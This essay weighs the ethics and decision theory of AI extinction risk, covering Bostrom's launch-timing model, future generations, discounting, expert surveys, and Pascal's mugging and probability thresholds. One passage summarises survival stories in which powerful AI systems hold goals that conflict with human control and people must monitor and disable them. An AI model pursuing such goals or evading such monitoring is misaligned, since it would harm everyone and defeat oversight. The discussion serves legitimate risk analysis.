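Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines that researchers learn to slow age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Some of his critics think he should have estimated how likely such advances are and included them in his main calculation. That criticism seems fair, since AI much weaker than superintelligence might help produce these advances, and much of the case for haste depends on there being no other way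 to avoid dying of old age.

### The old, the young and the worse off

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live, so the average person's best date won't suit everyone. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

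Many people think a government should give extra weight to those who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. But if we think old people are better off because they have already had long lives, we should give more weight to the young, who do better by waiting.

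Bostrom rejects the view that people have a stronger claim to extra years just because they have lived fewer so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old's shorter life so far gives her no stronger claim to the dose. He also considers the view that life beyond about 70 adds little, which would favour launching superintelligence much later. He suspects people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

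His argument about the poor is less convincing than his argument about the old. Poor people gain more from a successful launch only if they receive the treatments and a share of the new wealth, and the model assumes that they do.

### Caring about other people

An old person who would gain from an early launch may still prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who would gain from one, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. His reply is plausible as long as everyone concerned is already alive.

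This argument doesn't work for people who want humanity to continue after they die. They have a reason to wait for a safer launch, and the opposite wish, for humanity to end, isn't common enough to cancel theirs out. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He has said that he is working out what follows from the interests of existing people, without claiming that nothing else matters. He has also said that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

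Even a modest concern for humanity's future can change the launch date considerably. One critic supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in Bostrom's model do best for themselves by launching after about nine years, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they accept 696 years instead, they can wait about 22 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

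## People who would never be born

Whether people should give up part of their own lives for the sake of later generations depends on how bad it would be if there were none. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

If 8 billion people are alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. Counted in deaths, the gap between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the gap between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to agree that the first gap is larger, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

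His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have taken less than a second. Utilitarians would agree with him because extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. People who care little about the sum of happiness might also agree, if they think the greatest achievements in science, art and justice are still to come. Matthew Rendall quotes one estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse than killing 99% of people, measured by the number of people who would never live.

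Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's comparison to the public, but with 80% of people killed instead of 99%. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes as Parfit expected, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told participants that the future would be long and far better than today. In an American sample, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

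People were also more likely to agree with Parfit when the victims were zebras. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims' suffering and forget about the future. That seems right, but the 77% were told that the future would be wonderful, and nobody knows whether it will be.

### The total view and the person-affecting view

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, and a happy life counts equally whether the person is alive now or born in a thousand years. Extinction would prevent all the good lives that would have followed, and on this view that loss could be far larger than the loss of the 8 billion people who die.

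On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture describes this view as distinguishing making people happy from making happy people. Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because it would kill everyone and ruin whatever they hoped to leave behind. But people who are never conceived would not be additional victims, since they are not deprived of anything. Bostrom's calculation of the best launch date fits this view because it counts only people now alive.

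Parfit objects that our choices affect who is born. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that is cheap now but will cause a catastrophe in 300 years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations everyone alive is someone who would never have existed under a safer policy. If the people killed in the catastrophe had lives worth living, the policy wasn't worse for them, and it is hard to explain on the person-affecting view why the policy was wrong.

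The total view has a different problem. It implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided both problems but admitted he hadn't found one.

Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value. He points out that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren. But someone with a person-affecting view can reply that these are the hopes of living people, and the view already counts those.

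### How many lives are at stake

Kent made a rough estimate of the number of future people. He supposed that humanity survives for the billion years the Earth has left, with a population of about 10 billion and lives of about 100 years:

10^10 people × 10^9 years / 100 years per life = 10^17 lives

This is 10 million times the number of people alive, so including future people lowers his acceptable risk by the same factor, from 10^(−15) to 10^(−22) a year. The estimate leaves out other planets, where many more people might live and outlast the Earth.

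Kent sees no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive today to an unknown person in the future. He notes that British radiation rules require at least as much protection for people at any future date as for people now. But those rules concern people who will exist and don't imply that it is bad if fewer people are born, so they don't settle the dispute between the two views. Kent concedes that it's hard to say who is harmed when someone never comes into existence.

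Counting future lives reverses the comparison between the $10 billion safety programme and the health programme. When we counted only the living, the health programme was 250 times as good. On Kent's figures, lowering p by one in a million saves 100 billion expected future lives, at 10 cents each. That is 50,000 times the 2 million lives the health programme saves. The safety programme saves more lives in expectation if the future would contain more than about 2 trillion people, a total reached in only 20,000 years at 100 million births a year.

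Jones adds future people to his model much more cautiously. He replaces V, the value of the rest of a living person's life, with V + W, where:

W = number of future people, relative to the present population × value of each one's life

He counts one future generation, the same size as the present one, and values a newborn's whole life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This roughly triples the loss from extinction, so his baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In his random runs, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

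These figures again leave out most of the cost of ten years' spending. With the full cost included and a p₀ of 1%, counting one future generation raises the best level of spending from zero to a few percent of GDP. Counting Kent's 10 million generations raises it to about 99% of GDP.

### Lives 500 years from now

Leigh says economists often discount the future by 3% to 5% a year. At a yearly rate of d, a life 500 years away has a weight of 1/(1 + d)^500. The last column of the table applies the same rates to all the future lives in Kent's estimate, assuming 100 million births a year for a billion years.

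| Discount rate | Lives in 500 years that equal one life today | What 8 billion lives in 500 years count as | What Kent's 10^17 lives count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 8 billion | 10^17 |
| 1% | 145 | 55 million | 10 billion |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 3,000 | 3.3 billion |
| 5% | 39 billion | 0.2 | 2 billion |

An annual discount rate of 1% is enough to cancel Kent's factor of 10 million. At 5%, one person alive today counts for more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Leigh adds that the same rate would make Christopher Columbus worth more than everyone now alive.

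Discounting makes sense for money, because we can invest a dollar today and because later generations will probably be richer. Neither reason applies to lives. Someone killed in 500 years loses as much as someone killed tomorrow.

A better reason to discount is that something else might kill everyone first, so the future people would never exist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that we should discount future welfare by the yearly chance of extinction, if that chance is constant. At 0.01% a year, a life 500 years away keeps 95% of its weight, but Kent's 10^17 lives over a billion years count as only about a trillion.

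### A total without a limit

Counting only deaths among the living avoids the dismal theorem's infinite expected loss because at most 8 billion people can die, but that limit doesn't apply to future lives. If people settle other planets and the population grows faster than the discount rate, the discounted total of future lives grows without limit.

The expected number of future lives can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out eventually. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the future contains more than 10^17 lives, a 1 in 100 chance that it contains more than 10^18, and so on. This distribution has a fat tail with an index of 1, so its average is infinite, and any reduction in p would be worth any finite cost.

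Remote possibilities can determine the answer even when the total is finite. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* measures the future in population-years, or years of life for everyone now alive. A one in a trillion chance of billions of billions of population-years has an expected value of at least a million population-years.

We could avoid an infinite expected loss by assuming that the number of future people is finite, which may be true because humanity can reach only a finite region of space. But the limit is so high that the expected loss would still depend mostly on guesses about the largest possible futures.

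Alternatively, we could limit how much value happiness can add in any one period, however many people there are. Parfit rejects this because it puts no matching limit on the badness of suffering. A large enough population would be bad even if only one person in a billion suffered, because suffering would keep adding up after happiness had reached its limit.

### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the more dangerous we think the future is, the less we gain by making this century safer. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

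v(1 − r)/r

This is worth 4 centuries if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, and leave later risks alone, the gain is:

f × v

The risk, r, cancels out because a higher r means there is more risk to remove but also that the future we save is likely to be shorter. Even if we removed all of this century's risk, we would gain only the value of one century.

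Reducing the risk by an absolute amount Δ gains Δv/r. If v is 10 billion lives a century, the $10 billion programme saves about 50,000 expected lives when the continuing risk r is 20% a century, and about 1 million when it is 1%. The health programme saves 2 million lives, so it is better unless r is below 0.5% a century.

The gain from reducing risk is larger if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. *High risk, low reward* considers the case where a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%. Growth therefore mainly strengthens the argument for people who think the risk is low. Without growth, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five ninths of a century's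 value.

Thorstad also criticises an earlier estimate of Bostrom's, which assumed a population of 1 billion for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This is true only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. Humanity would need to keep the risk below 2 in a million per century to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving those 10 million centuries. Kent's estimate has the same weakness.

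Thorstad thinks the best reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. One reader of his work imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. With a billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million would save about 390,000 expected lives (the reader's own figure was 1.4 million). If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the same cut would save 10. Someone who gave the hypothesis only a 5% chance would still expect to save about 19,000.

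Thorstad considers the hypothesis that extinction risk will become very small poorly supported, but it can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. Suppose we think the risk will be the same in every later century, but we don't know what it is and consider every value between 0 and 20% equally probable. The expected length of the future is then infinite, because risks close to zero would allow such long futures. Thorstad's argument therefore works only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will never become very small.

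### Whether the future would be good

On the total view, extinction is a loss only if future lives would contain more happiness than suffering. If there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the expected value is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. A fifth of 10^17 lives is still enormous, so this doubt hardly affects the decision unless we think a bad future is at least as likely as a good one.

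Animals make the question harder. Leigh says there may be between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human, and cites an argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment. If so, total wellbeing on Earth may already be negative. But this could also be a reason to want humanity to survive, because future people might find ways to reduce the suffering.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers the view that we should maximise average rather than total welfare. If many others have already lived, avoiding extinction is good on this view only if future people would be better off than those others were on average. Otherwise extinction would be an improvement, even if every future person would be happy. It is hard to believe that happy lives would be bad just because earlier lives were happier.

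### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley object to the political consequences of treating the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. They say the argument "overshoots" because it would require people today to make extreme sacrifices, such as spending 99% of GDP on safety, for tiny reductions in risk.

Shulman and Thornley give other examples. A government might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new cures. No democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

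They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best safety measures already pass a cost-benefit test because they save so many living people, and further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the chance of the outbreak, and better monitoring could halve the chance that it leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other removes only another 0.25.

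On the total view, 0.25 percentage points is still a lot, because with 10^17 future lives it amounts to 250 trillion expected lives. Shulman and Thornley give longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, a good practical reason not to demand more from governments, but they don't show that the remaining risk is unimportant.

Cost-benefit analysis can include future people indirectly, through what living people would pay to protect them. This could justify building refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow humanity to recover. If 250 million American adults would each pay $20 a year for this purpose, the government could spend $5 billion a year on it. Longtermists could raise the amount by persuading more people to care about future generations.

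It isn't clear how much people would pay. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. But the median participant also thought that the world already spends 2%, or roughly $2 trillion a year, which is far more than it actually does. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranking is probably the better guide to what voters would accept, because it made people weigh preventing extinction against other things they care about.

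## How small the probability is, and whether it may be ignored

How much people should pay to prevent extinction also depends on how likely it is. Researchers have asked AI experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability, but their questions differ, and several also cover outcomes other than extinction.

### Surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question on this subject was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers may be higher than p because they include futures in which people survive but lose control, and because the question has no time limit, so a disaster in the year 3000 counts as much as one in 2030.

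In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, which he takes to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

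AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of those were eligible. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

Small differences in wording can change the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the same outcome but specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10%, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the extinction question's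 framing. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Grilo used for his power law, included separate questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks from June to October. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. What they estimated is close to the definition of p used here, but the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released.

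The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

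| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
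| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% |

Extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the 2026 figures are upper limits on what a consistent forecaster would give for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median was 12% for a catastrophe of this size and 3% for extinction from AI, or a quarter as much. With the same ratio, the 2026 figures would imply a p of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. This conversion is rough because the two groups of experts were different.

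Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did for a smaller AI disaster, but much lower probabilities for very large ones. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. In 2022, their median chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, compared with 12% for the experts, and their median for extinction was about an eighth of the experts'.

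Some prominent people give much higher figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the total by 2100 would be above 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

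### The case for a very low figure

A sceptic can argue for a low p by listing everything that would have to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once an AI system starts doing something dangerous, the effects would still have to reach the real world, spread widely, escape intervention, grow into a catastrophe for civilisation and defeat people's attempts to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If each of the five has a 1 in 10 chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

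There are good reasons to think some of these chances are low. Vermeer's team at RAND found that killing the last survivors would be very hard, even with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. AI may also never become powerful enough to do it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine four ways in which humanity might survive:

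- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- people ban the research that would make it so
- extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals

They mention two arguments for the first, that intelligence may not be one quantity that can keep increasing and that language models may never learn to plan well just by getting larger. But they reply that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would require competing countries to give up the benefits of AI together. AI systems might have goals that conflict with ours because resources are scarce and because we plan to control these systems. The more powerful the systems are, the more reliable our monitoring has to be.

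Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If a sceptic is equally confident in each one, assuming that those before it have failed, she needs to be 82% confident in each to get a total risk of 0.1%, and 97% confident to get one in a million. Cappelen and colleagues think anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident. That charge is more convincing against an estimate of one in a million than against 0.1%, particularly since they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, over a few thousand years.

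A sceptic can also underestimate the risk by multiplying chances that aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that companies are racing so recklessly that each of the four protections has a 90% chance of failing, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance. On average, each protection fails 27% of the time, and multiplying the four 27% chances together gives about 0.5%. But the chance that all four fail is actually 6.7%, because the protections tend to fail together.

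Low forecasts may also depend on governments acting to reduce the risk. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. An official can't use a forecast like that as a reason to do nothing.

### Combining estimates that disagree

An official who can't tell which forecaster is right can give each one a weight, which is her probability that this forecaster's estimate is the correct one. The expected number of deaths is then:

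N × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

N is the population, p₁ is the first forecaster's estimate and w₁ is its weight. The sum in brackets is the weighted mean of the estimates, which is the figure she needs. The median may be far from it. In the earlier example, nine of ten equally trusted advisers put p at 0.01% and one put it at 10%, so the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the median.

For the same reason, the doubling of the median in the AI Impacts surveys, from 5% to 10%, overstates the change in expected loss. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so for someone who trusts all the respondents equally, the expected loss rose by about an eighth.

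Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying the ten advisers' odds together and taking the tenth root. In the example, this gives about 0.02%, or 1.6 million expected deaths instead of 81 million. This method works well when the advisers have similar evidence and their answers differ mostly through error. But if their theories conflict and one of them is right, the ordinary mean is the correct calculation. The geometric method also gives a probability of zero if a single adviser says zero, as several people in the 2022 tournament did. With the ordinary mean, one adviser who says 100% can raise the result by 10 percentage points. The official should therefore choose the weights carefully instead of giving everyone with an opinion the same weight.

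Estimates that repeat each other shouldn't count as separate evidence. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary much less than researchers' do, but he thinks they probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys. They therefore add very little to the evidence, however many models are asked.

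The mean probability isn't always enough to value a safety programme. If the $10 billion programme removes one ten-thousandth of p whichever adviser is right, it prevents about 8,000 expected deaths at the mean p of 1%. But the adviser who says 10% may say so because he thinks the problem is too hard for money to solve. If the programme works only when the other nine advisers are right, it prevents about 72 expected deaths.

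### Acting on the less likely theory

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, shows why it is a mistake to act on whichever theory is most likely, although many people would want the official to do so. Suppose a doctor can treat moderate acne with a drug that will relieve it or one that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably produce the best result, but no sensible doctor would prescribe it.

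He uses the same reasoning to defend Weitzman's fire-insurance example. Suppose one adviser says your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Insurance costs $200, and the payment after a fire would be worth $500,000 to you. If you simply believe the first adviser, the insurance is worth $50 and you shouldn't buy it. But the combined probability is:

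0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

The insurance is therefore worth $230, and you should buy it even though you think the first adviser is probably right. Rendall's defence also applies to AI, if we have a reason to take the more worried adviser seriously. But we can't use it to work out how much weight she deserves, and at 30% instead of 40%, the insurance would be worth only $185.

### When the argument may be wrong

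An estimate of a tiny risk is only as good as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the chance of a mistake in the argument may be much larger than the risk it is supposed to measure. If q is the chance that the argument is sound, then:

risk = q × (risk if it is sound) + (1 − q) × (risk if it is flawed)

The CERN theorists' bound on the risk from the Long Island collider was 2 in 100 million, which Kent multiplied by the world population to get 120 expected deaths. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contained a serious flaw, and the risk in that case was 1 in 10,000, this would add 10 in 100 million to the risk. The expected number of deaths would then be 720, with 600 of them due to the possible flaw.

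Expert physicists do make such mistakes. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

Someone who calculates that p is one in a million has a similar problem. If the calculation has a 5% chance of being flawed, and p would be 1% in that case, the overall probability is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Arguments for a high p can be flawed too, but correcting for this makes less difference. If an argument puts p at 10% but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and p would be 1% in that case, the overall probability is 7.3%.

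This doesn't mean that every tiny risk is much larger, because for many fears the risk would be close to zero even if the argument failed. A new kind of toaster wouldn't destroy the world even if the argument for its safety had a mistake in it. AI is different because many people who know the subject well expect a substantial risk.

### Whether these numbers are probabilities

Some critics think these estimates shouldn't count as probabilities. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way an insurer can check a 1 in 500 chance of fire against thousands of houses. AI researchers may also have no special knowledge of how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system. A different wording of the question moved the median from 5% to 10%, so it is hard to believe that the respondents had a definite number in mind.

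However, a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide what to do. If it values every life at $10 million and turns down the $10 billion programme, it is acting as though the programme lowers p by less than 1 in 8 million. The official can use a range instead of one figure. Suppose she thinks p is between 0.01% and 10%, and that the programme would remove one ten-thousandth of it. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth funding if p is above 0.125%. She only needs to know whether p is above that threshold, but her range includes values on both sides of it.

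The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses an alternative, the maximin rule, in *Maximin* (2020). The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who always followed it could never cross a street, since the worst result of crossing is death. Sunstein agrees that it is a poor general rule, but he thinks it can be reasonable when we can't assign probabilities, one option might lead to catastrophe, and avoiding the catastrophe wouldn't cost too much.

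Maximin has strange implications for AI safety. The worst result without the $10 billion programme is extinction, and the worst result with it is extinction after we have spent $10 billion. Maximin therefore can't justify any measure that only makes extinction less likely. It could justify never building advanced AI, but only if we ignore the other ways humanity might die out, some of which AI might help prevent.

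The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a less extreme rule, which Rendall defends. Under it, well-grounded possibilities of disaster take priority over equally well-grounded hopes when human survival is at stake. Rendall thinks this rule would give better results than calculating the expected value of every gamble. He wants to limit it to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, where we understand how the disaster could happen. Otherwise it could justify almost anything, including a war now to prevent an imagined threat in the distant future.

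### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because they would give up little and might gain an infinite reward. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. But, as Rendall explains, the same reasoning supports other choices just as well. Going out for a hamburger instead also has infinite expected value, because someone who does so may still end up believing in God. There might also be a jealous god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's.

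Rendall argues that the loss from extinction would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter and we can compare the chance that an action prevents extinction with the chance that it causes it. His argument works if we count only people now alive, or if we also count future people and there is some limit on how many there could be.

Even a finite reward can outweigh a tiny probability in an expected-value calculation if the reward has no upper limit. In a story that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, a stranger demands a small sum and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom published a version in 2009 in which the victim is Pascal himself and the mugger promises a reward. The victim doesn't believe the mugger, but the mugger can keep increasing the reward. If you think there is a 1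 in a trillion chance that he can save as many people as he says, his promise to save 10^20 people is worth an expected 100 million lives.

We can avoid this if the chance that he is telling the truth falls faster than his promise grows. That is plausible, because larger promises are harder to keep, but it isn't guaranteed.

The mugger has much less power over an official who counts only people now alive, because he can't offer to save more than 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, she should refuse to pay him $10 if she thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is below about 1 in 8 quadrillion, whatever he promises.

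### Setting a threshold

A simpler answer is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He had calculated that a healthy 56-year-old man had about this chance of dying within the next day, and observed that such men don't worry about it. Condorcet later suggested about 1 in 145,000.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach with a much lower threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He thinks each person may choose their own threshold, and sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Part of his argument is that we live only once. A casino can rely on averages because it takes millions of bets, but someone who gives up a good life for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something wonderful will almost certainly get nothing in return.

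This reply to the mugger is attractive, but Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and we have no obvious way to choose between them. The result also depends on how we divide up the time. A 1% risk of extinction over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is right at Buffon's threshold, but only about 1 in 120,000 a month, which is far below it. Someone who applied his rule month by month would therefore ignore a risk that they would take seriously over a century.

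### The price of each way out

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that we should accept what expected value implies, even when it seems absurd. Wilkinson calls this view "fanaticism" when it holds that any chance of a good enough result, however tiny, is better than the certainty of a modest one. He accepts that this sounds wrong but thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, he argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her decisions depend on events she can't affect, such as how well people lived in the distant past or on other planets, and this seems odd.

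Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove a related result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you can save one person for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving ten people instead. You accept, and she keeps offering swaps that each multiply the number of people by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you have about a 1 in 5 billion trillion chance of saving 10^50,000 people, and will almost certainly save nobody.

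There are three ways to respond, and each has a severe cost:

- You can accept every swap. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it means giving up a sure benefit for an almost hopeless gamble.
- You can refuse at some point. They call this timidity, because you turn down a vastly larger benefit to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of getting nothing.
- You can say that each swap is an improvement but that the last gamble is worse than what you started with. Then "better than" isn't transitive, and someone could charge you for each swap and charge you again to go back to the beginning.

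Using a threshold is timid. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept about 9,200 swaps and then refuse the next one, even if it multiplied the number of people by a trillion instead of ten and lowered your chance by only a thousandth of its value.

The paradox needs far larger numbers than a decision about AI usually involves. If we count only people now alive, the swaps have to stop after the ninth, when the chance of success is still about 99%, because the tenth would involve saving 10 billion people, more than are alive. Kent's 10^17 future lives would allow 17 swaps. But counting that many lives makes very small probabilities important. Lowering p by 1 in a trillion would save 100,000 expected lives, though a person may reasonably doubt that anyone could know they had made such a small change.

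### A thousand small reductions

For AI, either p itself or the change that a policy makes to p might fall below a threshold. The medians in the surveys and the tournament are all above Buffon's 1 in 10,000, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times as high. But some forecasters give estimates below it, and about one in twenty forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk at roughly one in a million or lower.

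The change made by one policy is usually much smaller. The $10 billion programme lowers p by one in a million, a hundredth of Buffon's threshold, so an official who applied his rule to the change would treat the programme as worthless. Suppose 1,000 such programmes would together lower p from 1% to 0.9%. If she considers them one at a time, she will reject them all. As a single package, they would lower p by 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold, and she would count all 8 million of the expected deaths they prevent. The cost per life is the same in both cases, so her decision depends only on how the programmes are grouped.

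The same problem arises with seat belts. An American's chance of dying in a car on any one trip is only 1 in several million, but the chance over a lifetime is roughly 1 in 100. Someone who ignored the danger on each trip because it was so small would never wear a seat belt.

A much lower threshold doesn't avoid the difficulty. If $10 billion lowers p by one in a million, and each dollar has an equal effect, then $5 lowers it by about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is Monton's threshold. Two billion people could each ignore the effect of a gift of just under $5, although together their gifts would pay for almost the whole programme.

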